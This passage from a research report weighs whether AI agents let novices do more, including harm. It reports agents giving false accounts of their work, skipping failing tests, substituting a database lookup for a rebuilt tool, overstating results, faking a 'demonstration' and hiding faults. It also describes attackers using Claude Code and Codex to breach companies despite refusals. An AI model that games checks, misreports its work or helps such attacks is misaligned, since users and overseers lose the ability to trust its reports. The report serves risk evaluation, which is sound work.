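The participants in both studies were new to agents but not to the tasks. Most adults can tell a good holiday plan from a bad one, but a novice in biology or accounting often can't judge the result at all. The studies therefore probably understate how hard it is for a true novice to check an agent's work.

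### Writing the brief

Delegation removes most of the briefing errors that happen partway through a task, but it makes the first instruction matter more. Many of Shome and colleagues' participants feared that a badly worded request would set off a lot of unwanted work, a worry the researchers call "prompt gambling". Some responded by writing very detailed instructions. Others sent only the first step of the job, as they might have done with a chatbot. That works well in consultation, but the agent treated the first step as the whole task.

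Agents also guess at what users leave out. One participant asked for slides about bats and got photographs with very little text, which would have suited a speaker who already knew the subject. Another remarked that people don't think to mention what seems obvious to them, and that the agent doesn't ask about it.

The email task exposed a different kind of omission. All 20 students said the riskiest part was that the agent didn't ask for confirmation before sending the message, although most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts the work but regrets that the agent acted without permission. However, the task was to draft *and send* an email, and one student admitted having told the agent to send it. The agent may have done only what the students asked, even if that was more than they wanted. Delegation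 makes this error possible, because a chat model can only draft the email and the user has to send it.

A laboratory study gives a better idea of how much the brief matters. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, had 100 university students create small web applications by *vibe coding* with Claude Sonnet 4. In vibe coding, people describe the software they want and judge it by running it, without reading the code. The students could try a working sample of each application first, and the screen showed whether they had found all its features, so they had a good idea of what to aim for.

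The students scored 0.45 out of 1 on average. The researchers had built the samples with the same tool, so a complete result was possible. Students tended to do better if an expert rated their prompts more highly (a correlation of 0.48) or if they had higher scores on a computer science test (0.39) or a writing test (0.29). The correlations don't prove that better prompts caused better applications, and some students ran out of time when close to a solution. But all the students had taken an introductory computing course and had used AI for programming, so complete beginners might have done worse.

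An agent can also write most of the specification it works from. Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, followed 18 pairs of students who had a week to build and publish an application with agents. The course required the students to write a specification for each part before the agent wrote the code, but agents wrote 69% of the specifications, sometimes from a prompt of only a few words. This helps someone who doesn't know what a specification should contain, but they then have to notice if it describes the wrong product.

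### Supervising the run

Unlike a chat model, which waits for the user after each answer, an agent keeps working, so the user has to decide whether to wait, step in or stop it. The user can intervene unnecessarily or fail to intervene when needed.

Fourteen of Shome and colleagues' 31 participants had at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, whereas a chat user who runs a program herself sees it crash. Many participants didn't realise that anything had failed. Others thought the website was incompatible, or blamed their own security settings or mistakes.

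People also misread runs that were going well. When Operator asked users to take over the browser and sign in to Google Slides, some thought it was asking them to make the slides. One complained that it was "throwing the job back at me". A user who gives up at that point abandons a run that may need only a password. Some participants hesitated to send Manus a correction while it was working because they feared disrupting it. When a result was poor, several thought starting again would be better than asking for changes, which would discard the parts that were right.

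Showing users more of the agent's work didn't solve the problem. Manus displayed a detailed log, but participants struggled to find the important events in it. Which agent they rated easier to use also depended on the task. For slides, Manus scored 90.6 out of 100 and Operator 69.8, while for holidays Operator scored 88.8 and Manus 78.0. Each figure comes from only 10 to 13 people, but the reversal suggests that newcomers could also choose the wrong agent for a task.

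Many people don't want to hand over everything an agent could do. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 uses of agents in daily life and work. In their written answers, participants often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept some involvement, oversight or the final decision. Keeping the final decision lets users stop an agent from sending an email they don't want sent, but it doesn't help with mistakes they can't recognise.

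### How agents depart from what users want

Mittal and colleagues give a broader view of what users have to watch for, listing 23 kinds of delegation failure in seven groups. They used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and found 6,623 descriptions of failures. They counted cases in which an agent handled a job in a way its user didn't expect, but not those in which it simply lacked the ability.

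| Type of failure | Share of reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running on, wasting resources or stopping early | 29.0% | An agent stuck in a loop apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times |
| Departing from instructions or a plan | 26.8% | The user approved a plan and the agent quietly did something else |
| Giving a false account | 17.3% | An agent reported a change to 15 files but had left one of them as it was |
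| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | The user wanted only advice, but the agent started rewriting the work |
| Breaking social norms | 6.8% | An agent gave wrong answers with complete confidence |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | An agent revealed customers' names and reservation times |
| Passing the check but missing the point | 1.9% | Told to make failing tests pass, an agent marked them to be skipped |

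The shares measure what people complain about online, which can differ greatly from what they experience. In the survey of 73 experienced users, the number of people who had experienced a failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure. Neither source includes failures that users never noticed. False accounts and passed checks are especially likely to be missing, because they make failed work look finished.

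The mix of reported failures also changed between January 2025 and June 2026. Departures from instructions or plans fell from 31% of failures to 21%, while the share that involved running on, wasting resources or stopping early grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions and that users gave them larger jobs as a result. If so, people may lose some of the benefit of a better agent by asking more of it.

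Experienced users can catch these failures in ways that novices can't. One programmer stopped relying on the agent's summary and used a tool that lists every line of code the agent changed. A novice could run the same tool but wouldn't know which changes were wrong.

### Accepting the result

Users' enthusiasm for an agent is a poor measure of how well they judge its finished work. Shome and colleagues found that participants were charitable towards the agents even when tasks failed. One participant noticed that Manus had recommended courses that didn't exist, but anyone would have discovered that mistake when they tried to enrol.

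*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested people's judgement on a problem much closer to the treasurer's chart. Marketing and sales professionals were asked to find flaws in an AI model's analyses of sales data. The model, Llama 3.1, had written code and rewritten it until it ran without errors. Participants saw an explanation in plain language, which the researchers had corrected wherever it didn't match the code. Every task came with a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three people who did best earned a bonus.

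Even so, the first ten participants didn't consistently find any of the flaws, and all of them missed some that could have led to bad decisions. They were better at spotting mistakes in the explanation than at noticing what was missing. In one task, the model was asked how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed. When Virk and Liu set out the explanation in clear steps for a second group, eight of nine noticed. Adding alternative methods to each step reduced that to four of nine.

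Llama 3.1 is an old model, so a current agent would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But that wouldn't make people better at finding the ones that remain. Users of a real agent also have no researcher to make sure its explanation matches what it did.

Software seems easier to judge, because anyone can click a button and see what happens. Some people with no programming background have built working applications with AI. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a primary school teacher, one of the paper's authors, who wrote a specification, tested the application and had the AI correct its bugs. *Code for All* (2026) reports that a hackathon team with no coding experience finished a working web application similar to an example from the workshop. Both cases show that beginners can succeed, but neither shows how often they do.

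Applications can also look right while doing the wrong thing. In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) used three AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.7, to build four applications in stages, and found 23 such faults. Some were easy to see, such as a picture gallery that opened a different image from the one the user clicked. Others appeared only later, as when one gallery's favourites pointed to different pictures after the user reloaded the page. All three systems also dropped an earlier rule about scheduling speakers when asked to change something else. The researchers themselves checked the applications against expectations they had written in advance, so the study doesn't show how many of these faults a beginner would have caught.

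Beginners may know that AI code can look right and be wrong, yet still be unable to deal with the faults. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, a third of whom had no programming training. Those without training were about as aware of this problem as professionals. But they were more likely to give up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code, and theirs was the only group in which anyone reported never checking it. About 45% of the professionals reported always checking. The answers are self-reported, and most respondents used ChatGPT, so the survey is better evidence about AI-written code than about agents.

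An agent that runs its own code removes some of this work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites the case of a person who pasted 31 error messages in a row into an AI tool. An agent would have read those messages itself, but the wrong favourites would not have produced an error message.

In Pinto and colleagues' survey of students close to finishing a computing degree, 58% thought they could notice when an agent departed from what they wanted, but only 36% thought they could tell whether its code was correct. Their assignment also set a target of 100,000 lines of code, which a program could count. The three teams that reached it did so with generated code that their applications never used, which in one case the agent had suggested. Being able to verify a result therefore helps a novice only if the check measures what she wants.

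She could ask another model to look for faults. When Vir and colleagues planted 30 faults in four applications, the best model they tried found 26. Their own tool found all 30, but only after someone had specified what each part of the application was supposed to do, which is the same problem as writing the brief.

People can improve on what an agent makes alone when they are good judges of the result. In *VibeJam* (2026), 13 students worked with an agent to build 22 websites, which were more enjoyable, creative and attractive than the ones the agent built alone. The students could tell whether a game was fun without understanding the code, so they could delegate the work to the agent and then improve the result by asking for changes.

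### Would people with harmful aims do better?

Researchers can't recruit criminals for these studies, and the attackers reported to have used agents were not part of any controlled study. Evidence from everyday use applies to criminals better for some errors than for others.

A person with a strong motive would probably persist for longer than someone in a 45-minute session, but extra attempts help much less if they can't tell which one worked. Virk and Liu's bonus wasn't enough to make novices good judges of an agent's work, though it was only $6. Practice might improve their judgement, since Mittal and colleagues' participants found failures easier to notice if they had met them before. But Fawzy and colleagues found that people who did more programming without AI checked its code more often, while having used AI for longer made no clear difference. In Thorgeirsson and colleagues' study,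 students who used language models more often scored lower. Neither result shows cause and effect, but both are reasons to doubt that months with an agent would turn a novice into a good judge of its work.

Some failures would matter less to someone with harmful aims. They might not care that an agent exceeded its authority or changed someone else's files, and delegation regret would often be irrelevant to them. However, the three largest groups in Mittal and colleagues' list, which make up 73% of the reports, cover wasted or unfinished runs, ignored instructions and false accounts, which would hinder anyone. Someone with harmful aims also couldn't safely ignore every side effect, because an unexpected message or exposed data could reveal what they were doing.

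Someone planning a crime could also find it harder to get help. Ordinary users can show a faulty result to a colleague or describe it on a forum, as thousands of people did in the Reddit posts. Someone with a criminal purpose would have to hide it or find an accomplice, and another AI model might refuse to help. The laboratory studies reproduce part of this isolation. For example, Shome and colleagues' interviewers didn't answer questions about how to use the agents unless a tool seemed broken.

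A harmful project could be easier or harder than the everyday ones, depending on the task. Some computer crimes could be easier because they have a simple goal and an obvious sign of success, whereas slides and holidays depend on personal taste, which is difficult to put into a brief. A biological project would be much harder to judge than a holiday plan, and a novice might not discover a mistake until after weeks of laboratory work, if at all.

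## Agents tested without a novice

Testing an agent alone leaves out the mistakes a novice might make, such as forgetting a requirement, giving up on a working run or believing a false report of success. In the delegation formula, s·A·d, such a test measures only the agent's part, A, because the tester writes the brief (s) and marks the result (d). A high score therefore shows what the agent can do for someone who knows what to ask for and how to check the result.

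Three tests from 2026 cover work that could matter for misuse. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) assessed seven agents for RAND in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio of whether agents can rebuild published biological AI tools. AISI also tested three OpenAI models on its hardest simulated company network and reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

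| What the testers supplied | Operating biological software | Rebuilding a biological AI tool | Breaking into a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A written task, at three or four levels of detail | A scientific paper or its abstract, and the form the result had to take | One precise objective |
| Tools and materials | The program's code and documentation, and search tools | The training data, and a way for the agent to test its own work | A computer already connected to the network |
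| Budget for each attempt | Four hours | 12 hours on a graphics processor | Enough for runs of more than 40 hours |
| Scoring | Checks against known values and requirements | Data the agent had not seen | Whether the agent reached the objective |

A novice would have to provide all of this or find an agent that could. Some of the help is easy to overlook, such as Lee and colleagues' choice of tasks that fit comfortably within the time limit, which meant their agents were always working on something possible. A novice who has no result after four hours doesn't know whether the agent failed, the task was impossible or the agent needed another hour.

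### Choosing and operating biological software

Lee and colleagues had in mind someone with a life sciences background but no experience with specialised biological software. Many of these programs have no convenient interface, so users have to navigate the code, format the data and fix errors. The seven agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and three models with downloadable weights.

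The first part of the assessment had 61 questions about which program suits a job. On the 32 questions that only described a function, six of the seven agents scored above 80% when they could choose from a list of 53 programs, and slightly lower without the list. On the other 29, which described a particular project involving some risk, many scores were between about 30% and 70%. Refusals explain part of the drop, though agents that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets covered different jobs, so the added context may not explain the rest of the drop entirely.

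In the second part, the agents had to operate two programs and had ten attempts at each version of a task. Most of those that didn't refuse succeeded on some attempts but not all, and a single misstep often caused the failure. GPT-5.5 sometimes submitted a result that broke a basic requirement and didn't mention the fault, although it was visible in its own output. Grok 4.3 often decided that the computer was too weak to run the program, although its instructions said otherwise, and produced what it called a "demonstration" without using the program.

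Lee and colleagues think a person working with the agent could have prevented many of these failures by checking carefully and asking questions, even without knowing the software. They didn't test this. Their claim is plausible for Grok's mistake, which a user could correct in one sentence. But the user would have to know that the computer was adequate, and a novice might well believe a technical excuse or mistake the demonstration for the real result.

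The instructions varied in detail to represent users with different levels of biology knowledge, but more detail didn't reliably improve the results, and on one protein it made them worse. This suggests novices would lose little by leaving out the extra detail. However, an expert had already turned a vague aim into a defined task, because even the barest instructions identified the protein by its database code and, for the design task, set a numerical limit that the result had to meet.

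An agent that succeeds at this work keeps a novice from choosing the wrong program and from making most integration errors, such as giving one program's data to another in the wrong format. The novice can still make verification errors. Lee and colleagues didn't assess whether the agents' protein designs would work, and a real project would have to produce many candidates and filter them, first by computer and then in a laboratory.

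The two models that Lee and colleagues expected to be among the most capable, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, refused most of the tasks involving viruses or had them blocked by content filters. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the best models of that time could do those tasks.

### Rebuilding published tools

Some developers of biological AI tools describe their methods but keep the software private, partly to prevent misuse. Muthupandiyan and colleagues tested whether this stops someone with a coding agent from recreating a tool. They asked four agents, running on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, to rebuild selected functions of three tools. Each agent made three attempts at each tool with the full paper and three with only the abstract, for a total of 72 attempts. They scored each attempt by the rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the original's.

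| Tool | Average scores across agents and conditions | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 99% to 102% | $12.73 |
| Intermediate | 68% to 110% | $19.22 |
| Most complex | 0% to 101%, with no clear success | $31.24 |

The 101% in the last row came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the only agent that appeared to succeed at the hardest task. It had written a program that looked up known protein structures and returned them, instead of rebuilding the tool as the task required. Between 86% and 98% of its results were nearly identical to structures in a public database. The researchers caught this because they looked beyond the main score, which a novice would have had little reason to do.

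Claude Opus 5's attempts at the same tool show how much a user's ability to check results matters, even when an agent tries honestly. With the full paper, its three attempts scored 7%, 60% and 1%. A user who can measure the results would keep the 60% attempt, but one who picks at random would get 23% on average. Muthupandiyan and colleagues emphasise the best attempts in their summary because anyone rebuilding a tool would try several times and keep the best. That is reasonable for a user who has a test as good as theirs. Even the 60% score is partly misleading, because nearly all the structures lacked a feature found in almost everything the original tool produced.

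The two simpler tools are more worrying. An agent that rebuilds one does the design, programming and debugging itself, which removes most of the chances for a novice to make briefing or integration errors. The first brief also made little difference. On the intermediate tool, agents averaged 84.5% when given the abstract and 92.2% when given the whole paper. Some agents may have remembered parts of the original, since an automated check found clear signs of recall in seven of the 72 attempts and possible signs in another 17.

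A novice could still have failed by choosing the wrong scaffold. In a smaller experiment with one attempt per combination, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each did about equally well in two scaffolds, but Kimi K3 fell from 71.9% to zero in Claude Code, probably because it had trouble using the tools there.

Righetti, Lukosiute and Black explain in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity researchers at first distinguished chatbots, which make knowledge accessible to novices, from specialised biological models, which extend what experts can do. Agents that build specialised models on request weaken that distinction. But a novice would still have to know which model to ask for, obtain the training data that the testers supplied, and understand what to do with the output.

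### The hardest simulated network

AISI tests whether models can carry out a whole attack by themselves on simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which requires a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

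The newer network, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours in the headline, but its median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168. This is a very strong result, although 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

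It is also the clearest case for delegation among the three tests. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents received only the objective. They formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. In the student hacking contest, novices chose which outputs to pass back to the model and often left out important information. The agents didn't need a person to pass anything back, so no one could make briefing errors during the task, verification errors about individual steps, or integration errors. The objective was also short and success was easy to check, the two conditions that should bring a novice closest to the model-alone score.

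The test left out most of what a novice would still have to do. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter ones and vets people who want broader access, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A configuration mistake also gave the agents more internal access than AISI had intended, roughly what an attacker would have after gaining a foothold. The network had automatic defences but no security staff, so the agents never had to avoid a person looking for them. A real attacker would have to choose a target, reach it, escape notice and make use of the access. Specialists also defined the technical objective, although a current agent might be able to derive one from a vaguer request.

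AISI considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for what these models can do. More money, a better scaffold or a skilled person steering the agent could all improve it. The result sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for what a novice could do with the models because, as Zorz notes, the institute did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

The same model can do much worse on other targets, so a novice who had heard only about Zero Energy would expect far too much of it. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, gave GPT-6 Astra verifiable objectives against current, widely available software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% on the easy tasks and 30% on the medium ones, up from 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

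### Work that is hard to mark

The testers had to be able to score the results of all these tests. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say that AI does better on benchmarks than in real work partly because benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade. For novices, this means that the best evidence about A comes from tasks on which d is already high, and much less is known about A where a wrong result looks like a right one.

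Epoch AI, the research group where Hong, Burnham and Bye work, tried to fill the gap by testing models on its own work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, its staff gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 65% of the marks on average, but an article can meet most of the criteria and still be unusable because of the one it misses.

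Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models are almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Benchmark scores would not have helped someone choose the better agent for this work.

On research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also tended to rely on their first attempt and to prefer their own output to better work by people. An expert can get around both habits by telling the agent to try another approach and choosing the better result herself. A novice can also ask for a second attempt, but if she then asks the agent which is better, she is relying on the judgement that Epoch found to be biased.

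Agents' reports on their own work can also mislead. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which Epoch could tell from its own measurements. Someone who had only the write-up would have thought the project had gone much better than it had.

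A model-alone score doesn't show how much it matters whether an agent reports its failures accurately, because the tester checks the work and ignores the agent's report. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60 of 100 tasks, but one always reports success and the other reports half of its failures. A novice who trusts the first agent's reports acts on 100 results, 40 of them wrong. A novice who trusts the second's acts on 80 results, 20 of them wrong, and knows that the other 20 tasks need another attempt. Users who are less able to check the work depend more on the agent to report its failures accurately.

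Kirgis and colleagues ran another test of open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers judged both results poor and rejected them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, adds that the agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to get their work reviewed and how long the paper could be. A reader can tell from the finished paper that it is too long, but has to look through the record of the run to find out that the agent stopped exploring too early.

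Even experts may save less effort than an agent's speed suggests. When OpenAI and academic partners used coding agents to update ageing research software, much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying results, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*. This supports the view that delegation moves the bottleneck to checking, which the scientists could do but a novice often could not.

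### Half the time

METR measures agents by their *time horizon*. An agent with a one-hour time horizon completes, half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person one hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, mostly in software and with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, on METR's earlier tasks, and is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

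A 27-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds on half of tasks of that length, not that it can do 27 hours of work unsupervised. In four independent attempts, at least one would succeed 94% of the time, but a novice would benefit only if they could recognise the correct result.

How much shorter a task must be for the agent to be reliable depends on how its failures arise. If it is equally likely to fail in every hour's worth of work, its chance of finishing a task of t hours is:

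success = 0.5^(t/27)

The task can be only about four hours long for a 90% chance of success, and about 24 minutes for 99%. These are illustrative calculations, not METR's measurements. Real agents may fail more at the start, when they misread the brief, or recover from mistakes later, and either would change how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

If the length of task that an agent finishes 90% of the time doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow from four hours to 27 in about ten months, so poor reliability on checkable tasks is weak long-term protection against misuse. The trend is weaker evidence about the other two parts of the formula, because METR writes clear tasks and marks the answers itself.

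### What such a test would have to add

Testers could measure s without much expense by asking novices to write the briefs. Each person would read a plain description of the aim, write instructions in her own words, and leave the rest to the agent. Comparing the results with those from an expert's brief would show how much worse the agent does with a novice's wording. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price on Zero Energy, one run for each of 100 briefs would cost about $17,000. The figure for the intermediate tool in Muthupandiyan and colleagues' test would be about $1,900. Testers could use harmless tasks of similar difficulty so that volunteers wouldn't have to plan anything dangerous.

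The people who wrote the briefs should then see the finished work and the agent's own report, and decide whether to use the work, reject it or run the agent again. Someone who forgot a requirement when writing the brief is unlikely to notice that the result doesn't meet it. If different people wrote the briefs and judged the results, the test would miss this effect and make novices look more capable than they are. The tester would have to record the wrong results that people accepted as well as the right ones, and include work like GPT-5.6 Sol's lookup program, which scores well without doing what the user wanted.

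The study would also have to use agents that novices could obtain, with the safeguards those agents normally have. If a model refuses, participants should be free to choose another. If the task ends in laboratory work, someone would have to do that work by hand, as the participants in Active Site's trial did.

These tests would still leave out what novices do while an agent is running. Testers could estimate that effect by comparing participants who supervise the agent live with participants who only write the brief and judge the result. Adding a third group that uses the same model by chat would show whether delegation had helped at all. If the test without live supervision predicted the live results on several kinds of task, including some that are hard to mark, developers could reasonably use it between full trials.

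## Reported crimes by unskilled users of agents

Researchers can't ask novices to commit crimes with an agent, but they sometimes recover the records of people who have. In June 2026, the cybersecurity research group OALABS published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, a detailed account of an attacker who seemed to know little about hacking and left most of the work to agents.

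### At least 14 companies

The attacker had broken into a server belonging to a friend of the researchers and was using it to run two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, against other organisations. The owner found the intrusion and downloaded the attacker's working folder, which held the agents' instructions, tools and written reasoning. OALABS collected more than 1,000 agent sessions and files describing breaches of at least 14 companies.

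The count of 1,000 sessions may be too high, because the attacker had stolen that copy of Claude Code from a software developer and it still contained the developer's own sessions. OALABS describes the 1,000 once as sessions it collected and once as "attacker sessions", so some may be harmless work on websites. The figure of 14 is a minimum and is based partly on files that the agents wrote. Agents sometimes overstate their success, but OALABS also had the session logs, which are better evidence than an agent's summary.

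In the breaches described in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker usually gave Claude a vague order and let it carry it out. The agent looked for weaknesses, wrote the programs it needed, checked that it had access and collected the data. Claude blocked nine requests and Codex one, and the attacker got past most of those refusals. Both models were at least a generation old by then. Current agents are more capable but may also refuse more, so the case is only a rough guide to what the same person could do today.

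### Errors the agents prevented and errors they didn't

The attacker gave the agent poor instructions, but this mattered little because the agent could find the missing details by examining the target. The best agent in the student hacking contest had also started from a bare instruction. Success was also easy to verify during the task, because being able to read a system's files shows that an agent has broken in. Because the agent ran its own programs, the attacker had few chances to make integration errors.

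Making money was harder to delegate. The agents estimated what each company's stolen data was worth and suggested ways to profit from it, but a novice could not have told whether the estimates were realistic. Most of the refusals also came at this stage. Nothing in the logs confirms that the attacker earned anything, though the attacker could have sold data without the agents' help, leaving no record in the logs.

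The attacker was also careless about secrecy. They left complete records on a machine whose owner could copy them, and asked Claude to help edit a CV that contained their real name. These mistakes came from decisions the attacker hadn't delegated, about where to run the agents and what else to use them for. An agent's skill at breaking into networks doesn't relieve the user of those decisions. Lawful users also make mistakes in supervising agents, but those mistakes rarely expose them to prosecution.

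### Four measures of the same crime

Whether this counts as uplift depends on what "doing better" means for a criminal.

| Measure | What the records contain | Uplift over the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Access gained | Breaches of at least 14 companies | Probably large, if the attacker lacked the skill to do it unaided |
| Harm done | Stolen data and passwords, with no record of their later use | Real, but of unknown size |
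| Profit made | No confirmed income | Not shown |
| Escape from detection | The attacker's records and identity | None shown, and possibly negative |

The last entry may be negative because the agents kept thorough logs. Someone working by hand would have left the researchers far fewer records to read.

Profit is a poor measure for deciding whether a model is safe to release. A company whose customer records are stolen suffers even if the thief never sells them, and someone who wants to cause a disaster may not care about money or arrest. Harm is the best measure in principle, but it can take months to appear and is hard to attribute to one breach. Access is easier to count and comes earlier, so it is probably the most useful warning sign, as long as people don't treat it as a measure of damage.

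The amount of content an AI produced can be an even more misleading measure of harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an advertising company that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with more than 8,900 articles in some 20 languages. Yet Anthropic saw little sign that real readers took an interest in most of what it found. The amount of delegation is no better a measure, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches in the report.

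Anthropic defines uplift as the additional harm that AI makes possible, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Its investigators have to estimate what the same people would have done without AI. The definition covers an expert who works ten times faster as well as a beginner who does something for the first time, so reported uplift is evidence about novices only when the user was a beginner.

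### Who could have done it without AI

Anthropic has published reports on criminal use of its models since early 2025, and the cases involve people with very different abilities.

| Case | Ability without AI | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Apparently skilled | At least 17 organisations potentially affected in a month |
| State espionage, 2025 | Skilled | About 30 targets, some of them breached |
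| Ransomware sales, 2025 | Low, according to Anthropic | Packages on sale for $400 to $1,200 |
| Fraudulent remote jobs, 2025 | Low, according to Anthropic | Workers kept technical jobs at large companies |
| Political hacking, 2026 | Unclear | At least 14 of 42 targets breached |

The extortion case shows how easily reports can confuse skilled and unskilled users. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) calls the operation sophisticated and says the criminal gave Claude Code a file of preferred methods, which a novice would have had trouble writing. Yet *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* presents the case as an example of people with limited technical skills doing what once took skilled programmers.

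The espionage campaign was a case of skilled use. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. The group built its own scaffold around the agent, and a person directed the final removal of data. Outside researchers doubted the account because they had found agents relatively ineffective at automating attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute has since seen agents repeatedly break into its hardest simulated network, which weakens that objection. But even if Anthropic's account is right, it shows what experts gained by automating work they understood.

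The ransomware seller is closer to a novice. Anthropic concluded that this person could not have written the encryption or fixed faults without Claude, and based this mainly on their reliance on it for everything difficult. Reliance is weak evidence of inability, since people also delegate work they could do themselves. The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but still relied heavily on Claude to write malware. The report gives the ransomware's prices but not the number of sales, so the seller's profit is unknown as well.

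Anthropic has better evidence that the North Korean workers lacked basic skills. They used Claude to pass interviews and do programming jobs, and the report illustrates their questions with simulated examples, such as how to use an email program and what a smiling emoticon meant. However, an employer gives a worker defined tasks and colleagues review the code, so the companies they deceived were providing much of the direction and checking that a novice working alone would lack. The workers also needed step-by-step guidance, which is closer to consulting an AI than to delegating whole tasks to it.

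Novices had benefited from consulting AI even earlier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) includes a case involving a novice. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reports that this person used Claude to develop malicious tools they couldn't have made without it. The case weakens any claim that agents alone made computer crime accessible to beginners.

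Anthropic presents the political hacker of 2026 as a sign that AI can turn a minor activist into a serious threat. Working alone, the hacker stole data on party members and donors and built a search service that exposed people linked to a political movement. But the hacker also built a custom scanning tool, managed several agents at once and exploited an undocumented flaw. Claude helped with much of this, and Anthropic doesn't establish what the hacker could do beforehand. The case is strong evidence that one person can now do a team's work, but much weaker evidence that a novice could.

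### A skill score for 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Claude graded each user's technical sophistication from their prompts and use of tools. That grade was only weakly correlated with the rest of the account's risk score (r = 0.28), so differences in graded skill accounted for roughly 8% of the variation in that score (0.28 squared).

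Guru and colleagues infer that the people who gain most from AI aren't necessarily the most skilled. That may be true, but the grade partly measures how much expertise the work required and how advanced the tools were, so a beginner can look like an expert if an agent supplies both. Experts can also be mistaken for beginners when they type prompts like "look into this", which is a reason for caution about OALABS's judgement of its attacker.

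The choice of accounts could also have weakened the correlation. If investigators notice some accounts because the user is obviously skilled and others because the activity is obviously dangerous, skill and danger will look less closely related among banned accounts than they are among offenders in general. The researchers also kept only accounts with enough detail to classify.

About 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, but people who used only the chat interface had similar risk scores. This is surprising if agents give criminals a large advantage, especially since the scoring method adds points for using an agent. The score combines intent, the model's ability to help, and actual or potential consequences, so it doesn't measure how often people succeeded. Chat users may have been more skilled or asked for more dangerous things.

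The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also report that more people of low and moderate skill used Claude during live attacks, not just to prepare for them. Experience would help with the decisions people still made themselves. In the September report, Anthropic observes that they chose whom to attack and how to make money, and judged whether the results were any good.

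### Missing failures

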